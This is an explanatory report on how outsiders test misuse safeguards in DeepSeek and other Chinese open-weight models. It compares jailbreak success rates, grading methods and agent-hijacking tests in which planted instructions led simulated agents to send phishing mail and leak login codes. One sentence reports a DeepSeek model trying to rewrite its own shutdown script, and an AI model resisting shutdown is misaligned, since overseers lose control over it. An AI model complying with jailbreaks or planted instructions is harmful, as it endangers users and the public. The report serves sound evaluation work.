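# Outside tests of misuse safeguards in DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight AI models, and what they imply for risk

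## Chinese open-weight models and the safeguards that outsiders test

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numerical parameters set during training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through the developer's services. Most of the leading Chinese language models are open-weight, while most of the leading American ones are closed. Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, outsiders have been testing whether Chinese models refuse to help with cyberattacks, weapons and other harmful work, and whether they still refuse when users try to get around their safeguards.

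Chinese developers began releasing their models openly while they were trying to catch up. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues begin their account in *Beyond DeepSeek* with two shocks in late 2022: US export controls on the chips that train large models, in October, and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT a month later. The models have since spread well beyond China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses use them widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the best closed models. It also found that much of this use is hard to track.

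How capable these models are matters as much as how well they refuse harmful requests. Shen (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, notes that open-weight models used to trail closed ones by months and that recent Chinese releases have narrowed the gap. The open frontier is the highest capability available in any open-weight model at a given date. Based on measurements in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, GLM-5.2 was probably at the open frontier when the Beijing company Z.ai released it in June 2026. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy, told Shen that the Chinese government itself may eventually decide that such models are too dangerous to release with open weights.

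### Safeguards, and the three ways to reach a model

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping a person do harm. After its main training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. The developer then trains it further on example requests with preferred replies, adjusting the weights until the model is likely to refuse harmful requests and answer others normally. This refusal behaviour is called a model-level safeguard because it is part of the model itself, and anyone who downloads the weights also receives it.

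Other safeguards, called system-level safeguards, operate outside the model. A service's operator can filter each request and answer, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and ban users. These safeguards protect only the service on which the operator has installed them, so the ones a user encounters depend on how that user reaches the model.

People who use the developer's own app or programming interface (API) can encounter both kinds. For example, DeepSeek puts server-side filters around the model on its web portal, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The operator also learns something about its users. DeepSeek's privacy policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, provides for collecting a user's approximate location from their IP address and for detecting unusual logins.

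A third-party host is a company that downloads a model's weights and sells access to the model from its own servers. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the very permissive MIT licence, so it has little control over what these hosts do. The refusals trained into the model come with the weights, but each host decides whether to add filters, monitoring and bans, and how strict to make them. The original developer cannot ban a host's customers.

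When a user runs a model on their own hardware, there is no operator, so only the model-level safeguard remains. The user can alter the file that contains it.

Under a risk policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek assesses its hosted services and its weight releases separately, because the guardrails on its servers are not included with the weights (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Before any open release, DeepSeek must test the model without those guardrails in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Provider-side guardrails can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews reports that in one test, which concerned shutdown and not misuse, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without them and 12% with them.

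A tester has to choose how to access the model, and the choice affects the result. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding filters, to match what a self-hosting user would get. It did not test the model through Z.ai's API or any third-party host, and it warns that results there might differ. The American closed models in the same safeguard tests ran with their public filters switched on. The comparison fairly reflects what a user of each product encounters, but it is a poor way to judge whether Z.ai trains refusals better or worse than an American developer does, because only the American models had filters as well.

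### How testers ask, attack and grade

As a harmless example of the procedure, suppose a publisher has trained a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel, and a tester wants to know how well the training holds. The tester writes twenty questions, each about who committed the murder in a different book, and first asks them plainly. A grader marks each reply as a refusal if the model declines and as compliant if it names a culprit. If the model declines eighteen, its refusal coverage, the share of forbidden requests it declines when asked plainly, is 90%.

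The tester then asks the same twenty questions inside a role-play, with the model cast as a librarian who has no secrets from readers. This role-play is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. If the model now names a culprit for 15 of the 20 questions, the attack success rate is 75%. The model may have already answered two of those fifteen without the jailbreak, so a reader needs the rates both with and without it. The model may also have named the wrong culprit, and a grader who checks only whether it answered will still count that as a successful attack.

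Real tests follow the same pattern with more harmful requests. CAISI's cyber benchmark has 30 requests, on topics such as planning attacks and evading defences. Many cyber tasks are dual-use, meaning that a defender may have good reason to ask for the same help as an attacker, so each request has a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI submits each request without a jailbreak, and then with the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks, picked separately for each model. With 30 requests, one changed answer moves the score by more than three percentage points.

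Language models grade whether a reply is "fully compliant". CAISI also measures what share of the relevant keywords a reply contains, since a model may comply with a jailbreak and still produce nothing useful. Its biology benchmark also scores compliance and detail, but not accuracy.

The same publications also cover agent hijacking, an attack whose victim is the model's user. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as reading mail or editing files. In agent hijacking, a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads to make it act against its user. CAISI tests for this in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Someone who jailbreaks a model wants the harmful output for themselves, whereas the user of a hijacked agent has asked for nothing wrong. Good resistance to hijacking is therefore weak evidence that a model will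 refuse to help a criminal user.

### The models

Most of the tests cover eight releases from three companies. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, an update of R1 | DeepSeek | May 2025 |
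| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | April 2026; V4 Pro updated in August |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | DeepSeek | October 2026; a Flash version by 13 September |

The same model name can refer to different sets of weights. Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026) distinguishes the April release of V4 Pro from the August update, which an outside tester found substantially safer. A test of "V4 Pro" in May therefore covers a different model from one in November. Anyone who downloaded the April weights can keep running them after the update.

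### Who tests, and what they stand to gain

Government institutes that test advanced models, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have the best access. Both gain standing when officials and companies rely on their measurements. CAISI also works for a government that is competing with China, and in Congress the House Homeland Security Committee's recommendations begin with a call to "Build the American Alternative". Unflattering findings about Chinese models help that effort. CAISI's capability tests used versions of closed American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, and such access is hard to get without the developers' goodwill. However, CAISI describes its test configuration in detail, and it reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

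Security vendors sell protection or testing, so a finding that worries buyers also helps them sell. TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Are Rising Fast. Should You Trust Them?* describes one such vendor, Holistic AI, founded in 2020 to help companies govern their use of AI. The firm's own article, *The Chinese AI Surge* (2025), appears beside a pitch for its continuous risk testing. But according to the article's headline, a Chinese model matches or beats Claude and GPT in safety tests, so the commercial incentive is probably to publish striking results, which are not always bad ones.

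Rival developers have the most direct stake. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sells access to closed models and loses business when customers choose a free download. It also has staff who build such tests for a living, which is a reason not to dismiss its findings outright. There is strong suspicion of it in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. DeepSeek has also evaluated its competitors. According to Parameter's *deepseek flags safety bypass risks in open ai models*, it compared R1 and V3 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba and rated its own slightly above average.

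Non-profit researchers have no model to sell, but groups such as FAR.AI, which tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test* (2026), depend on donors. Alarming results help them raise money and argue for regulation. Other non-profits grade companies instead of attacking models. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers about matters such as external testing before release, and it ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest.

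Chinese third parties are closer to the developers, which is both useful and awkward. DeepSeek paid for *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Concordia AI reports that it designed and ran the tests itself, that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings. Those terms remove the most direct pressure to report favorable results, but a consultancy still wants the next commission. Concordia AI also has a second interest, because it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the risk framework whose "red lines" DeepSeek's new policy draws on.

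The state-linked research academy CAICT tests models together with an industry alliance, which brings companies in but limits what outsiders can learn. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests that found high risks in Chinese models. Most of the results are anonymised, so readers often cannot tell whose model failed.

As of mid-2025, China had no public equivalent of CAISI or UK AISI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that CnAISDA, which represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes, did not appear to have a structure of its own for testing advanced models. By July 2026, China was developing a state-led safety benchmark. Its concerns include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, but neither is misuse in the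 sense used here.

### Why so much rests on outsiders

Developers usually publish no safeguard results of their own, so readers can't use them to check outside tests, even though every side has an interest in the results. Z.ai, for example, published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but, CAISI notes, no results for safeguards, cyber capability or resistance to hijacking.

Z.ai is typical of leading Chinese AI companies. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The result was available by launch for nine models (1.1% of the total). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure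 for 813 releases.

The count covers only published tests, and companies may have tested in private. Some certainly document a good deal for the authorities. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a registration process for AI services that has a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages among its core requirements. The percentage also gives each release the same weight. The nine companies made 857 releases in five years, so many must be minor variants, for which few developers anywhere would publish a separate safety study. The figure for launch-day disclosure is harder to explain away, because people decide whether to download a model at launch.

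Exceptions have become more frequent. In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek published an evaluation of R1 and V3 in *Nature*. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) describes this as the first time a major AI company has published a peer-reviewed account of its own models' safety risks. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) lists several more exceptions from the autumn of 2026. Tencent issued an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of severe risks, a first for a large Chinese AI company, and Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

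DeepSeek's December policy goes further on paper by requiring future model cards (the descriptions that accompany a release) to state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to release the model. But ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full safety analysis for its most capable models.

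## What an attack success rate shows: industry tests of DeepSeek R1 in 2025

In January 2025, within days of R1's release, the American networking and security company Cisco attacked the model with 50 harmful requests and got an answer to every one. *Fortune* reported the result on 2 February in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025).

R1 is a useful case for learning to interpret attack success rates because several groups tested it or smaller related models in different ways and got very different numbers. DeepSeek has since replaced R1, and newer comparisons such as *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) use later models like DeepSeek V3.2, but testers still publish attack success rates for each new release.

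### The Cisco test

Cisco ran the test with the University of Pennsylvania. The team drew its 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark with 400 text requests on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical weapons, misinformation and harassment. For each request, software generated a series of jailbreak prompts, and the attack succeeded if any of them got the model to comply. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's replies, to zero to make the results reproducible. The assessment cost less than $50.

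The same team published the method and most of the other models' rates in a technical paper (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*). The last column below compares each model with R1 using Fisher's exact test. Each value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally easy to jailbreak.

| Model | Weights | Attack success rate | Successes out of 50 | Probability (two-sided) |
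|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 100% | 50 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 96% | 48 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 86% | 43 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 64% | 32 | below 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 36% | 18 | below 0.001 |
| o1-preview | Closed | 26% or 56% | 13 or 28 | below 0.001 |

SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives an attack success rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview, while Sabbaghi and colleagues give 56% for the version of the attack that they also used on R1. The lower figure may come from an earlier run. By either figure, o1-preview was far harder to jailbreak than R1.

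Fifty successes in fifty attempts support, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 94% for requests like these under this attack, but they do not prove that R1 would answer every harmful request. If the true rate were r, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be r^50, which drops below 5% when r is below 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.94.

A sample of fifty requests is too small to show that R1 is more vulnerable than Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The two differed by two requests, a gap that would appear about half the time between equally weak models. The headline comparison, however, was with the best closed models. SecurityWeek compared R1's 100% with o1's 26% and gave the other rates only as a range from 36% to 96%, so its readers could not tell that the 96% belonged to an American model anyone could download. A variant of the same attack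 succeeded against GPT-4o 94% of the time, which is also too close to 100% for a sample of fifty to distinguish.

Cisco also broke its results down by type of harm, but the breakdown adds little for R1, which complied with all 50 requests and so with any chemical or biological ones among them. If the requests were spread evenly over six categories, each category would have about eight, and eight successes out of eight support a true success rate of only 69% or more. The test is therefore much weaker evidence about weapons than about harmful requests in general.

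Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. Its test could not show this because it did not include a version of R1 trained differently. Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained without DeepSeek's methods, did nearly as badly.

### One try or 240

An attack success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. At the default settings in the technical paper, the software writes 16 prompts in each of 15 rounds, or 240 for each request, and the attack counts as successful if any one of them works. The team developed the prompts on small open models and then used them on larger ones. When it sent Llama 3.1 405B only the most promising prompt for each request, the attack succeeded 34% to 56% of the time, depending on the small model used. When it sent all the prompts, the rate was 84% to 96%.

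Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) set out the arithmetic of repeated tries in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 tries and 91% after 240. Real tries are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a model can have a very high attack success rate under a persistent attack while refusing most individual prompts.

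A benchmark from Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, comes much closer to measuring a single try. For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experienced testers wrote 500 jailbreak prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Every model gets the same prompts, with no follow-up. For each prompt, the testers also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful reply would contain. Three language models vote on each question, and the tested model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers.

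R1 scored 78, the highest of 26 models, against an average of 42. On the 180 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, it scored 77. Llama 3.1 405B scored 23, close to o1's 22, although its result in Cisco's test was indistinguishable from R1's. Other open-weight models fell in between, including Qwen 2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 61 and the French Mixtral 8x22B at 60.

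The results for Llama are compatible because it resisted most single jailbreak prompts but failed when software could keep trying, whereas R1 did badly under both conditions. R1 was therefore much easier than Llama for a casual user to misuse, but there was little difference for someone running an automated attack at a dollar or less per request.

The testers had developed the prompts on other models, so the prompts were not tailored to R1's weaknesses. They also wrote a harmless counterpart to each prompt, to check whether safer models were refusing everything on the subject. R1 refused 0.6% of these counterparts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest risk score at 14, refused 22%. Llama 3.1 405B refused 5%, so an open-weight model could be fairly robust without refusing nearly as many harmless prompts as Claude did.

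### Tests of R1's smaller relatives

Two other tests from 2025 used distilled models, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. These models have 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, so their results may not apply to R1.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, tried three jailbreaks on one of DeepSeek's largest distilled models. All three work over several messages. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* mentions high success rates but gives only examples, without figures or comparison models. The examples show that the jailbreaks could work, but not whether DeepSeek's model was weaker than its rivals. In one example, the model first gave a general overview of malware with little practical value, and it wrote code only after further prompting. A grader who looked only at the first reply could have judged that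 attack a failure.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, do give figures. They used HarmBench to compare five distilled models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Attack | DeepSeek distilled, 32B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions | GPT-4 Turbo |
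|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 40% | 22% and 34% | 10% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 41% | 25% and 3% | 3% |
| Persuasion | 19% | 15% and 11% | 12% |
| Automated search (TAP-T) | 53% | 63% and 48% | 58% |

The distilled model's main problem was that it failed to refuse many plain requests. It answered 40% of them, and jailbreaks written by people made almost no difference. GPT-4 Turbo answered only 10% of plain requests, but automated search raised that to 58%. Wu and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly resilient to this kind of attack, but the success rate was only five percentage points lower than for GPT-4 Turbo. The attack worked about half the time or more on every model in the table. DeepSeek's advantage is clearer on requests for copyrighted text, which the larger distilled models never reproduced.

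Some of the paper's other figures should be read with caution. For PAIR, another automated attack, an earlier version of the paper gives GPT-4 Turbo a success rate of 33.8%, but the revised version gives 22.3%, the same figure it gives for a different attack. If the new figure is a copying error and the earlier one is correct, GPT-4 Turbo was only slightly more robust to PAIR than the 32B DeepSeek model, which had a rate of 36.7%. Wu and colleagues also report no successful chemical or biological jailbreaks of any DeepSeek model, yet one of their examples shows a distilled model giving a multi-step synthesis for a banned pesticide. The reported zero is therefore not good evidence that these models were safe in that area.

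### What counts as a success

All these rates also depend on the grader. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and graded the replies in three ways. One attack translates the request into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% with a grader that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that also judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

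Graders that sound stricter do not always give lower success rates. For an attack built on fictional scenarios, the success rate was 0% when graded by a specially trained classifier and 37% when graded by the language model. Without reliable human labels for the replies, it is hard to know which rate was more accurate.

The tests of R1 used better methods than phrase matching. Cisco's team used HarmBench's own grader and checked the successful jailbreaks by hand. In *FORTRESS*, the automated verdicts agreed with human ones 89% of the time. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain R1's poor results. However, the tests used different methods, so it is a mistake to rank models by figures from separate tests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on such mismatched comparisons.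 Cisco's 100% for R1, *FORTRESS*'s 78 and the 94% that CAISI later reported for R1-0528 all measure different things.

Even a perfect measure of whether a model complies would miss much of what determines harm, including whether the model's answers are accurate. Cisco counted affirmative answers and did not report in its post whether anyone with the relevant expertise checked them.

A reply may also contain only information that a search engine would find. Unit 42 acknowledges that information on several of the things it asked for is readily available online, and it worries more that a model could gather it into a usable form. *FORTRESS* is stricter because its questions are meant to identify help beyond what is easily accessible elsewhere. But Knight and colleagues concede that their testers lack the deep specialist knowledge of real malicious actors, which limits how well they can judge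 whether a reply gives such help.

A simple success rate also leaves out severity, so a harassing message counts as much as help with a chemical weapon. *ROK-FORTRESS* gives more weight to more severe harms, although someone still has to choose the weights.

### DeepSeek's own figures

The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports DeepSeek's own safety tests of R1, both alone and behind the filter that DeepSeek runs on its services. The filter first checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it passes the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to withdraw the reply.

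On HarmBench, 35% of R1's responses were safe without the filter and 89% with it. GPT-4o scored 73% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83%. DeepSeek attributed R1's weak result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. This can explain only part of the result, because copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench's text items and R1 without the filter failed on 65%. Cisco's team also drew its sample from HarmBench's standard requests, which are separate from the copyright ones, and R1 failed on every request in the sample. Some of the unsafe material was in the reasoning that R1 writes out before its answer. With the reasoning hidden, its score without the filter rose to 58%.

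DeepSeek also wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and combined them at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o graded the replies. The table gives the percentage it judged unsafe.

| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
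| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

These figures support the main finding of the outside tests. R1 was only slightly worse than GPT-4o when asked plainly, but jailbreaks more than tripled its rate of unsafe replies. DeepSeek attributes this to the greater jailbreak risks that open models face because people who run them locally have no filter. The missing filter cannot fully explain the result, since V3 without a filter did far better than R1. The two models share the same base and differ in their later training, so something in that training probably made R1 easier to jailbreak. This comparison supports Cisco's suspicion about DeepSeek's training methods more strongly than Cisco's own test did, though it does not identify which part of the training was responsible.

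With the filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain questions, perhaps because the wording of a jailbreak is easy to spot. But the filter also increased refusals, which rose from 6% to 27% on the plain questions and reached 87% on the jailbreaks. DeepSeek did not report testing the filter against an attacker that keeps adapting, like Cisco's software. A strict filter can withstand such attacks. Sabbaghi and colleagues succeeded only 2% of the time against Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 with a built-in filter.

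DeepSeek's results suggest that the web-hosted R1 could respond very differently from a downloaded copy. Unit 42, which tested a downloaded DeepSeek model, had seen no reason to expect a difference between it and DeepSeek's web-hosted models. DeepSeek published the instructions it gives the reviewing model and advised other companies offering R1 to add something similar.

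## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek: jailbreaking and agent hijacking told apart

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1. It was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models by a government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that when CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models answered 8%. In a separate test, AI agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by a third party.

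The jailbreak result is about how much help a criminal can get from the model, while the hijacking result is about the danger to an honest person who uses it. They are easy to confuse because the jailbreak rates, 94% and 8%, also differ by a factor of about 12.

### The jailbreak test

CAISI tested the DeepSeek models alongside Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. The whole evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that CAISI built with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

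CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own servers, without the filters DeepSeek adds to its web service. It could not have run GPT-5 or Opus 4 locally, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not let anyone download them. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) therefore mistakenly describes the entire comparison as a test of locally run weights.

The malicious requests covered areas such as harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. With the jailbreak, the DeepSeek models helped with most of them, while the closed American models and gpt-oss did not. The gap between 94% for R1-0528 and 8% for a typical American model is far too large to be due to chance. Even if CAISI had used only 20 requests, R1-0528 would have answered about 19 and the American model about two. Two equally weak models would show a gap that large in fewer than one in a million such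 tests.

R1-0528 was also the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. V3.1, released three months later, did better on the performance benchmarks, so DeepSeek's models had become more capable without becoming harder to misuse. Ticong gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. These probably describe individual topics or models, since NIST's 94% falls just outside the DeepSeek range.

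CAISI used a well-known jailbreak, whereas Cisco's software wrote up to 240 new prompts for each request it tested on R1. Someone who wanted to misuse R1-0528 would therefore have needed only an existing technique. Using a familiar jailbreak may also have made the American models look safer than they are, because developers can train a model against jailbreaks they have seen. Their rate of 8% under a known attack does not guarantee a similar rate under a new one.

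A model's usefulness to a criminal also depends on how skilled it is. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%, according to Ticong. At the time, a would-be hacker could choose V3.1, which nearly always agreed to help, or GPT-5, which was much better at the work but usually declined.

### The hijacking test

Agent hijacking, which CAISI also calls indirect prompt injection, can start from a website or a code repository as well as from an email.

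CAISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model, for agent hijacking before it evaluated DeepSeek. It used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The agent receives a legitimate task and simulated tools for carrying it out, and comes across the attacker's instructions while it works.

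In the DeepSeek evaluation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials, all in a simulated environment. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. NIST's factor of 12 is an average for R1-0528, and users can't work out from it alone how often an agent will be hijacked. Twelve times as often would mean 12% of the time if attackers hijack the American models 1% of the time, but 48% if they succeed 4% of the time.

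### Why the two should not be merged

Suppose a small travel agency uses a DeepSeek agent to read its mail and update bookings. A message arrives that looks like a hotel confirmation but contains an instruction to forward the next login code to an outside address. The agent does so, and a thief gets into the agency's account. Meanwhile, a fraudster downloads the same model and jailbreaks it to write fake hotel confirmations. The agency is the victim in both cases, but changing how it uses AI can protect it only from the hijacking. It could require a person to approve every outgoing message or switch to another model, though the fraudster would still have the downloaded copy.

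Better refusal training might not help the agency either. To refuse the fraudster, a model needs to recognise a harmful request, but an instruction to forward a message is ordinary when it comes from the user. It is dangerous here because a stranger wrote it, so the agent needs to keep track of who is giving the instructions.

Tests of both jailbreaking and agent hijacking have since found that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a family of open-source models and compares one of them with three Chinese models as agents. The test includes 194 malicious requests directly from the user and 40 tasks with planted instructions. The last column counts agents that gave the attacker no actionable help, whether or not they refused outright.

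| Model | Direct requests fully refused | Planted instructions fully refused | Planted instructions, no actionable help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71.6% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.6% | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.8% | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| K2-Horizon | 58.2% | 2.5% | 37.5% |

Kimi K3 refused 11 percentage points more of the direct requests than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the two scored the same on planted instructions. GLM-5.2 came first on both measures, so they are not completely unrelated. Only 40 tasks had planted instructions, so one changed outcome moves a score by 2.5 points, and the small differences in the last column mean little.

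CAISI found a sharper contrast in July 2026, when publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 but the model answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. *K2-Horizon* reports much weaker resistance to planted instructions in GLM-5.2 than CAISI did, probably because the paper uses different attacks and scoring.

Press coverage of the DeepSeek evaluation often blurred the distinction between jailbreaking and agent hijacking. TechRepublic's headline for Ticong's article called DeepSeek's models "easier to hack", and the article introduced the hijacking results as a "similar story" to the jailbreak results. "Hack" fits what happened to the simulated users in the hijacking test, but a person who jailbreaks a downloaded model has not broken into anyone's system. A business owner who reads the headline might conclude that criminals need to attack a company's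 copy of DeepSeek to misuse it, when they can download their own.

Axios reported the 12-fold hijacking figure and left out the 94% jailbreaking figure, so its readers learned about the risk of using DeepSeek but not about the help it would give a criminal. It also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, who defended the evaluation and said it confirmed that Chinese models "are easier to subvert", a phrase that could refer to either finding.

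The difference between jailbreaking and hijacking also matters for policy. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios that he hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking result is a good argument for such a ban, because officials who do not use a DeepSeek agent cannot have it turned against them. The jailbreak result gives the ban little support. LaHood also spoke of AI programs that foreign adversaries could use for malign purposes, but a ban on government devices would not stop those adversaries from using the model.

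### Is the weakness Chinese, or open, or a matter of training?

DeepSeek's models differ from GPT-5 and Opus 4 in at least two ways, since they are Chinese and open-weight. Comparing them only with closed American models cannot show which difference matters. gpt-oss is therefore the most informative model in the evaluation, because it is American and open-weight.

NIST gives a single 8% figure for the four American reference models. If that is an equal average, gpt-oss answered at most about a third of the requests, even if the other three answered none. Under Ticong's range, gpt-oss would be at 12% or less. Even if we rely only on CAISI's finding that no American model assisted with a majority of requests, the gap between gpt-oss and R1-0528 is more than 40 percentage points. Open weights alone therefore do not explain DeepSeek's result.

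OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), its study of how people might misuse the model. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco attacked eight open-weight models, including the smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, as well as DeepSeek V3.1 and models from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Cisco also found gpt-oss-20b fairly robust, with relatively low overall attack success rates that were roughly consistent with OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which the model refused 96% to 98% of the time. But across the eight models, attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, so a model that resists one well-known jailbreak may still fail in a longer conversation.

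The hijacking results for gpt-oss are less clear. CAISI concluded that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, so it may have been no better than R1-0528. The factor of 12 comes from a comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4 only. gpt-oss may therefore have resembled the closed American models when users tried to jailbreak it, but DeepSeek's models when third parties tried to hijack it. If so, OpenAI's refusal training did not protect it as well against planted instructions.

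Nationality is also a poor explanation for the jailbreak gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is American, and it did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's earlier test. More recent evidence comes from *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which measured jailbreak success on requests involving privacy, illegal activity, misinformation, hate and other harms:

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Attack success rate with jailbreaks |
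|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | Open | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | China | Open | 45.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | United States | Open | Above 30% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | United States | Closed | Above 30% |

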